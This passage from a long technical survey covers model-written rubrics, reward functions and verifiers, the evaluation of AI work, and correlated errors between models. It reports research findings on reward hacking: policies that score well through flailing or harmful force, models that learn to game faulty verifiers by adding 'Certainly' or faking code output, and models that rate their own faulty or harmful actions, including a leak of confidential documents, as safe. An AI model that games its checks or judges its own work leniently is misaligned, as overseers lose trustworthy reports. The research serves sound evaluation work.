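| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.1's own rubrics were of little use, since guessing would score 50%, but the same model judged well with human criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Unmatched criteria aren't necessarily wrong, but the missing human criteria clearly mattered. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per prompt, but stayed at about 57% when it sampled up to 32 self-written rubrics.

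The missing criteria sometimes concerned whether the task could be done as stated. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that asked for the rate failed and one that assumed 3% passed. As with tests, an agent may make the same assumption in its work and in its rubric. But the gap of more than 20 points comes from pairs chosen to be misleading, so it should be smaller on ordinary work.

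A newer model did better when the requirements could be found in documents. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6-sol write rubrics for due diligence, the review of documents before a business deal. A single call recovered about 78% of the experts' criteria. Combining free-form generation with separate searches through contract provisions, named entities and stated facts raised this to about 87%. In their ablations, each new kind of search added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. An agent should therefore search its source material in different ways instead of generating more criteria by repeating the same method.

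The larger search produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, too many for a usable rubric. The best 30 would have covered about 82% of the experts' criteria, but the 30 that an automatic ranking chose covered only 24%. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, so it could easily discard a requirement that appeared only once. These figures come from four tasks, and the same model determined which criteria matched.

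### Criteria that are easy to satisfy

An agent with a rubric will naturally revise its draft until every item passes. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves the work. The study used 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics by medical experts. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, and three other models wrote rubrics from the question alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers as little as possible to pass every generated criterion, and a separate judge applied the expert rubric to the answers before and after the edits.

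Only the rubrics written by Opus-5 led to a significant improvement, with the revised answers passing 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. A self-written rubric may thus be good at detecting that a revision has damaged a draft, but passing all of it is weak evidence of improvement. Edits that satisfied the expert rubric also did little to raise scores on the generated ones, so the two kinds of rubric seem to require different improvements, and the generated criteria aren't simply too easy.

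Training on a rubric can make answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions, using automatically generated rubrics and a strong judge. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

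The probable reason is that criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried only 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The human-written HealthBench rubrics had the same imbalance to a lesser degree, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Adding items about false claims, irrelevance and length seems worthwhile, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

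Criteria can also become less informative as the work improves. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both answers and rubrics. All answers to the same prompt received identical scores on 32% of test prompts after 200 training steps, and on 44% after 1,000. A tie may mean that the rubric is too easy or that the answers are all alike, so their method compares the answers' wording and meaning, and revises the rubric only if the answers differ. An agent can do the same with its drafts, but it shouldn't delete an essential requirement just because every draft meets it.

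### Criteria that favour the author's style

A model might also write criteria that suit its own writing style, though the evidence for this is less direct. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) kept the better of two answers concise and made the worse one longer or more heavily formatted. Judges with generated rubrics then generally chose the better answer less often, but comparing alternative answers while writing the rubric reduced the problem.

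The judge's preferences can add to this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The result applies only to how models use a rubric, since experts wrote the criteria. An agent that writes the answer, the criteria and the verdicts could have both problems. Specific criteria that point to something in the text leave less room for either.

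## Writing reward code for reinforcement learning

Some skills are hard to learn from the score alone, even when they are easy to score. To teach a simulated robot hand to spin a pen, a designer could reward each completed spin, but an untrained hand moves almost at random and may never complete one. Designers therefore write a denser reward that also gives credit for progress, such as keeping the fingertips close to the pen. In a survey cited by Ma and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. A language model can write the reward code instead, and a program can run the trials.

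### How EUREKA searches for a reward

EUREKA, the 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, introduced the loop that many later systems adapt:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code with a short description of the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment tested.
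3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy under each working reward function.
4. The fitness function scores the trained policies, and the system keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
5. The system tells GPT-4 how the fitness score and each component of the winning reward changed during training.
6. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of the winner, and the cycle repeats for five rounds in total.

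The search is for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A is the training procedure, A(R) is the policy it trains to maximise R, and F is the fitness function. GPT-4 wrote R, but people had written F. For 20 of the 29 tasks, F recorded only whether the robot had succeeded.

Step 5 matters because GPT-4 can't tell from a low fitness score what went wrong. One generated reward for turning an object in the hand had a term for rotation, a term for the distance between fingertips and object, and a penalty for spinning too fast. If one of these terms hardly changes during training, GPT-4 can rescale it or rewrite its formula. Without feedback on the individual terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

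EUREKA's generated rewards equalled or beat those written by experts on 24 of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The reported figure of 83% for tasks on which they outperformed the experts seems to include ties, because 24 is 83% of 29. The system also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, which no one had managed before.

### When a model also writes the fitness function

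In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove the need for F. The user supplies only a written description of the system and the goal. A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, proposes a metric for success, writes code that computes it from the recorded behaviour, and writes more code to rank the candidate reward functions. Three evaluators built this way vote on the best reward function in each round.

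They ran the whole search ten times on each of five tasks and scored the final policies with their own metrics. The table shows two of the tasks, making a four-legged robot run fast and making a quadcopter hover near a target.

| Source of the reward | Robot's forward speed (higher is better) | Quadcopter's distance from target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the simulator | 7.04 | 0.42 |
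| Search with model-written fitness, best of ten | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Search with model-written fitness, average | 5.30 | 0.75 |
| Search with human-written fitness, average | 7.01 | 0.46 |

The best run beat the simulator's own reward on both tasks, but the average run was much worse. The researchers used their own metrics to identify the best run. A user without a fitness function would have ten reward functions and no trusted way to choose among them. Human-written metrics also made the runs more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of the robot's speed from 2.50 to 0.41. They helped much less on the other three tasks.

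Other systems automate more of the search but keep a trusted F. In *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model arranges its reward functions in a search tree and rates how likely each is to produce an expert-level policy. The rating helps at the start, when most candidates have a fitness near zero and F can't be used to rank them. Its weight shrinks as the search goes on.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) gives an agent much more freedom. The agent can search the full record of earlier attempts with command-line tools, keep notes, and decide which reward to develop next. But the program that trains and scores the policies runs outside the agent's environment, and the agent can't alter the scores. On ten tasks with simulated hands, the average success rate was 29.9% higher than the mean of the comparison methods.

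### Which parts of the loop matter

These systems differ in their models, tasks and training procedures, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under matched conditions. BIRD divides every method into the same stages: a model proposes rewards, a check screens them, reinforcement learning trains policies, an evaluator scores the policies, and a selection rule determines what to develop next.

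The researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of reward functions, was the strongest overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

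They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- Keep the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward during training, instead of the final version.
- Summarise the feedback before giving it to the model.
- Use task success as the fitness.
- Show the model the last four turns of the search.

More elaborate ideas often made no measurable difference. One, tried separately, checked before training that each reward function scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. The test is sensible, but it rejected none of about 600 candidates, so a strong model's reward functions need to be tested on harder cases.

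Combining simple choices produced two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, which differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S is supervised and uses the fitness function supplied with the benchmark. ERA-U is unsupervised and uses a vision-language model, which ranks candidates from video frames of the trained policies. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second, so a model's judgment can largely replace the fitness function on these tasks.

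The researchers developed ERA-U by comparing settings on four tasks, using the benchmark's success rates. A trusted measure therefore influenced ERA-U's design, although ERA-U has no access to such a measure during a search. The ranking held when the researchers excluded those four tasks.

The vision-language judge also became less reliable as policies improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. If this is typical, an unsupervised search will have trouble distinguishing good policies from very good ones. This finding is tentative because the sample was small.

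### High scores for strange behaviour

The BIRD researchers then asked whether the high-scoring policies did what a person would want. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected).

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies in the sample earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips show robots flailing their limbs. To test whether reinforcement learning caused the problem, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and another that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

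The walking reward combines upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but these terms don't describe a gait. A reward can also be unsafe even if people wrote it. In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the human-written reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

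Someone judging from video wouldn't reliably catch this, because force isn't visible. Human completion ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The researchers recommend giving a model-based judge the relevant measurements, such as speed, along with the video.

This was a small study, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). But the HumanoidBench result doesn't depend on fine distinctions, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

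Ma and colleagues had seen the same gap in 2023, when they replaced EUREKA's automatic feedback with written comments from a person watching a humanoid run. The resulting policy was slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the one with the best automatic score. A better search can't close this gap if F leaves out what people care about. For a robot that touches patients, F should include a limit on force as well as the success rate.

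### Common faults and how to detect them

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat a bad reward function as a program to debug, whereas a search can discard it without any explanation of why it failed. Most of their tasks are small grid worlds in which an agent gets a reward only at the end. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards for the steps along the way, and an agent then trained briefly with each reward function.

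| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Each forward step earns 0.02, so the agent walks in circles | Mean reward above 0.5 but success below 20% |
| Misread interface | The code treats action 0 as a direction, although it means "turn left" | Check the code against the interface documentation |
| Weak shaping | The bonuses are too small to guide exploration | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |

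Flooding and misread interfaces recurred, while weak shaping was rarer and harder to distinguish from other training problems. On the larger DoorKey grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 58.3% of the time with the model's first version of the reward code. Success rose to 97.6% when the model could revise its code up to three times using the results of the short runs.

The diagnostics for flooding and weak shaping both need a trusted success rate. Two running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the reward was in the thousands. This triggered a flooding warning in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. The warning could also do harm in tasks where success was defined. On KeyCorridor, another grid task, average success was 71% with the flooding detector and 100%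 without it, though with only three runs each.

Wang and colleagues also varied the information the model received when revising its code.

| Information for the revision | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with the list and automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, most of the gain came from the list of common faults. Adding the warnings raised both averages, but the differences weren't statistically clear. In another test, the researchers put the list and full interface documentation in the first prompt. None of the evaluated reward functions then misused the interface, and revising them brought no clear improvement in any of the six combinations of model and task. An agent should therefore have this information before it writes its first reward function.

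### Repairing a reward function

One of the DoorKey runs shows how flooding works. In simplified form, the model's first reward function was:

```python
def reward_fn(event, reward, state):
    if event == "picked up key" and not state["has_key"]:
        reward += 0.2
        state["has_key"] = True
    if event == "opened door" and not state["door_open"]:
        reward += 0.25
        state["door_open"] = True
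    if state["has_key"] and not state["door_open"]:
        reward += 0.01
    return reward
```

The agent can collect the bonuses for the key and the door only once each because `state` records that it has received them. The flaw is the 0.01 reward for holding the key, which the agent receives on every step until it opens the door. After waiting 25 steps, it has earned as much as it would for opening the door.

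The training procedure discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so waiting indefinitely is worth 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, or four times the door bonus. Reaching the goal also earns a reward, but an agent early in training has rarely reached it, so the rewards it has experienced favour standing still with the key.

| Version | Main changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29% |
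| Second | Removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for exploring further to the right | 67% |
| Third | Raised the key and door bonuses to 0.5 and added more exploration bonuses | 78% |
| Final | Removed the continuous exploration bonuses and added a penalty after 60 steps without movement | 99% |

The last figure comes from 3,000 episodes of training and the others from 500, so the final changes don't account for all of the last increase. The first version's 29% success rate was also above the 20% limit for a flooding warning. Under the published thresholds, no automatic warning would have fired. The model probably found the flaw because its instructions for revising the code listed per-step bonuses as a common fault.

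There is also a more systematic repair. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a value Φ that represents progress, and the extra reward for a step is

0.99 × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, as long as Φ is zero once an episode ends. Suppose Φ is 0 at the start and 0.2 when the agent has the key. Picking up the key then adds 0.198 to the reward, and each step spent waiting with it subtracts 0.002. The reward functions in this study didn't have to follow the formula, so they weren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

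### Tasks that come with their own verifiers

Reinforcement learning for language models requires many tasks with automatic rewards, and models now write many of them. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes each task for a copied website, along with a program that inspects the site's final state and returns a reward of 0 or 1. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) divides the work among several agents, including one that writes a reference solution to a command-line task and another that writes the verifier.

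*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires each generated task to satisfy two conditions:

R(initial state) = 0 and R(reference state) = 1

In *UI-Mate*, each verifier must reject the state in which the agent starts and accept a reference state in which the task is complete. This check catches tasks that give full reward for doing nothing and verifiers that reject the reference state, but it misses cases where the verifier and the reference state are based on the same misreading of the task. A separate stage therefore tries to break each verifier and repairs any faults it finds.

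A verifier for `merge` might draw random times with many decimal places. It meets both conditions because it rejects an empty function and accepts a correct reference. But intervals with such times almost never touch, so the verifier also accepts the version that uses `<` instead of `<=`. Wrong verdicts are common enough to matter at scale, since even the best verifiers in tests by Yin and colleagues rejected about three in ten correct solutions.

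Developers have also begun training models to write such tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding a model for producing tasks that are difficult and correct, and calls this ability "far from perfect". Its developers keep monitoring the tasks after training starts and use the model's attempts as new evidence to audit them.

### How training repeats a verifier's mistake

A faulty verifier does more damage in training than in a single task, because each verdict changes the model. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task by computing for each one

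advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight versions of `merge`. Two are correct, three use `<` and three crash.

| Version | Advantage with a correct verifier | Advantage with the faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | +1.73 | +0.77 |
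| Uses `<` (3) | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Crashes (3) | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The faulty verifier gives the `<` versions the same reward as the correct ones. Because there are more `<` versions, training reinforces the wrong program more overall. The verifier repeats this mistake whenever the task comes up again. If every version eventually passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from the task.

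Random mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives wrong verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
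| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

The models could avoid the false rejections by changing their output format, but when the verifier accepted wrong answers, they got no extra reward for improving. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of their ordinary working. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output, which replaced the arithmetic they could already do. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, because a model can learn to trigger a fault often even if it rarely does so at first.

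Ordinary test suites may do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 small Python tasks. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and another used about a hundred generated tests per task. After 400 training steps, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, although the original tests had overstated success by 8.4 points during training. Zhang confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded false passes were real bugs.

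The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because some errors are easier for a model to learn than others. "Certainly" works on every question, while a wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually useless on other tasks. In Zhang's experiment, the share of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. However, the experiment covers only small models and short training.

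Generated verifiers could well behave more like the arithmetic ones, because a single pipeline can build the same flaw into thousands of tasks. In 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, for example, the test reader counted skipped tests as passes, so a model that learned to make tests skip would have been rewarded on all of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives other examples of reusable flaws, such as a verifier that accepts the first number in a response or treats printed text as proof that a program works. It recommends attacking verifiers with automatically generated inputs before training.

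Zhang's study suggests another check that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger test set. This count largely predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80. The method needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, which a newly generated task may not have.

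*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so watching the training logs for signs of trouble is not a good substitute for checking answers independently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, warns that the problem grows as training with verifiers spreads to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the criteria themselves may be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of the model's responses for correctness during training and using the results to correct the updates. Someone building tasks at scale should therefore set aside part of the budget for checking accepted answers by a method that doesn't rely on the verifier.

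## Choosing who evaluates: the same session, a fresh one or another model

An agent that has just written `merge` can evaluate it in the same session, give it to a fresh session of the same model, or give it to a different model. With each successive option, the evaluator has less in common with the author, but the evaluation takes more resources.

| | Same session | Fresh session, same model | Another model |
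|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Shared | Only what someone passes on | Only what someone passes on |
| Reading of the task | The author's | Formed again, often in the same way | Formed again, sometimes in the same way |
| Weights (internal parameters) | Same | Same | Different |
| Training data | Same | Same | Overlapping |
| Incentive | To finish its own task | Depends on its instructions and training | Depends on its instructions and training |
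| Extra cost | One more question | Reading the task and the work again | The same, plus a second model to set up |

A fresh session loses much of its advantage if the reviewer gets the author's summary of the task instead of the original specification, because the summary may contain a misreading.

Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from an engineering standard for checking critical software:

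- Technical independence means that the evaluator doesn't share the author's conversation, reasoning or tests. It may also run on a different model.
- Managerial independence means that the author's own loop doesn't start, configure or stop the evaluator.
- Incentive independence means that the evaluator's objective doesn't depend on the author's success.

An agent that launches its own reviewer may achieve the first kind but not the second, because the agent can reword the task or keep asking until a reviewer approves. Switching to another model does not provide the third kind if the new model is also rewarded when the work passes.

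### Self-attribution bias

Asking a follow-up question in the same session takes the least compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking in the same session makes a model more lenient. They define the bias as a tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

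Researchers presented work to ten models in three ways. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response. The researchers separately varied whether the model had really written the work.

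The main tests covered four situations:

- Models rated the correctness of their patches for SWE-bench issues.
- They judged the security of patches written after someone had planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices.
- They rated the risk of actions in 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving phishing or scam emails.
- They rated their own actions in a simulated company where they could leak confidential documents by email.

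In the first situation, hidden tests determined which patches were correct. In the baseline, a correct patch had about a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than an incorrect one. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format. The models mostly raised their ratings of incorrect patches, where leniency does the most harm. In one of the security experiments, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself.

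Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote the work made little difference. When they kept the baseline format and varied only the stated author, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Moving the work into a new conversation did reduce it, partly by definition, because they use ratings from a new conversation as the baseline for measuring the bias. But those ratings also matched the hidden tests better.

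The bias was usually much weaker when another model had written the work. On patches from another model, the same-session formats also separated correct patches from incorrect ones 99% of the time. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other people's patches could therefore miss the bias. The experiments used short, simple interactions, so the size of the bias in a session lasting several hours is unknown.

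*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit from fresh sessions. The experiment used 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh session. Planted errors may understate the advantage of a fresh session, because the model didn't make them.

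### A fresh session and another provider

Sion and April compared all three arrangements for writing software tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and tested its own work. Fresh sessions of the same model then wrote more tests, as did GPT-5.5, a model from another provider. One verifier saw only the specification, and another also saw the code. In the most thorough procedure, the verifier wrote tests from the specification alone, froze them, and then added more after reading the code.

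The comparison of the tests used 46 seeded faults, each a small deliberate change to a correct reference program. Fourteen were in a service for documents and payments, 17 in one for booking rooms and 15 in one for lending equipment. Each service went through five runs. Tests that wrongly failed on the reference program, called false oracles, didn't count towards detection.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected | False oracles | Extra tokens per run |
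|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
| Fresh session, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
| Fresh session, specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Fresh session, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| Another provider, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

The planned comparison was between the builder and the thorough fresh session. Of the 46 faults, the fresh session detected 11 more often than the builder did, the builder detected 1 more often than the fresh session did, and they tied on the other 34. The difference is statistically significant, but all of it came from two of the services. On the lending service, they detected the same faults.

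The payments service used keys to recognise repeated payment requests, so that customers wouldn't pay twice. The builder correctly tied each key to the user, as the specification required, but never tested this. In all five runs, its tests therefore missed a seeded fault that tied the key to the login session, along with a similar fault in the paging of results. Across five runs, the thorough fresh session caught these two faults in six of ten chances.

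In most runs, fresh sessions that started from the specification also raised two of the points that Sion and April had deliberately left ambiguous, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder and the other provider's model never raised either point.

The result for the other provider is much less conclusive than it looks in the table. The study compares only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, and it used little more than half as many tokens. The builder also produced a correct program every time, so the study didn't test the case where a different model should help most, which is when the builder has misread the specification. The comparison between the builder and the thorough fresh session doesn't isolate the effect of starting fresh either, because the fresh session also saw small faults that its tests had missed and could add tests for them.

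Even a small share of wrong tests can block many correct programs. If a single failing test was enough to block a release, the thorough fresh session's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this came from a bug in the test runner, which called every test function without its arguments. One builder diagnosed the bug from the failures it received. With the bug fixed, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, although fewer than one test in a hundred was wrong.

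### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this question long before language models, because some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

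Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs, given each program's failure rate, would have been only about 126.

About half of the faults found involved more than one program. Several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. Knight and Leveson didn't think an ambiguous specification was to blame. Some parts of the problem were apparently harder, and different students made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson limited their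 conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that multiple versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of same-system pairs and 55% of different-system pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

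Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. One bad program accounted for more than half the failures before voting, and two good programs can outvote it. But as with CODET, voting fails when most of the programs share a mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Varying the prompt made little difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, where a builder most needs a second opinion.

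### How much another model adds

Models also agree on wrong answers when they judge or answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

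Correlated errors limit the value of extra judges, just as they limit the benefit of averaging checklist items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel's accuracy was about the same as the best judge's on one dataset (72.0% and 71.8%) and clearly lower on another (77.7% and 84.2%). The questions included many on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings.

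If an author and an evaluator agree on something false, nobody notices. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and r is the correlation between their errors. In one set of measurements, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these correlations to a first model that accepts 20% of false claims. The error rates are illustrative.

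| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Using an evaluator from a different model family helps a little, but choosing a slightly weaker one cancels most of the benefit, and a better evaluator from the same family helps more. The measured rates are consistent with this. On average, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims. For two models from the same family, the average was 9.8% or 8.4%, depending on the method used to read the models' judgments. Both methods read the judgments from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact figures may not carry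 over to ordinary reviews. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

The best evidence for using a verifier from another model family comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a verifier accepted were counted. The gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Strong solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Each verifier saw only the problem and the answer, so a fresh context alone didn't remove the disadvantage of self-checking. Some of the difference may come from the mix of solvers, because a strong model has more errors to filter out when it checks weaker models' answers.

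This result seems to conflict with Sion and April's because the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues asked models to judge answers by reasoning alone, and a verifier that reasons like the model that wrote an answer will accept the same mistakes. Sion and April asked for tests of code that was already correct, which a program then ran, and the main problem was that the builder's tests covered too few cases.

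The value of self-review also depends on how much the model has already checked. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by two older families. Asking the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to check again adds little. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, which had spent more than twice as long on each draft. Claude had probably already caught most of what a second reading could find.

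A builder choosing an evaluator should therefore measure how many of the author's actual errors each candidate catches and how much correct work it rejects. A model from a different provider is worth including in that comparison, but the difference in provider is weak evidence that the model is independent of the author.

### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that uses a separate evaluator. One agent plans an application, a generator writes it, and the evaluator operates the running application in a browser, as a user would.

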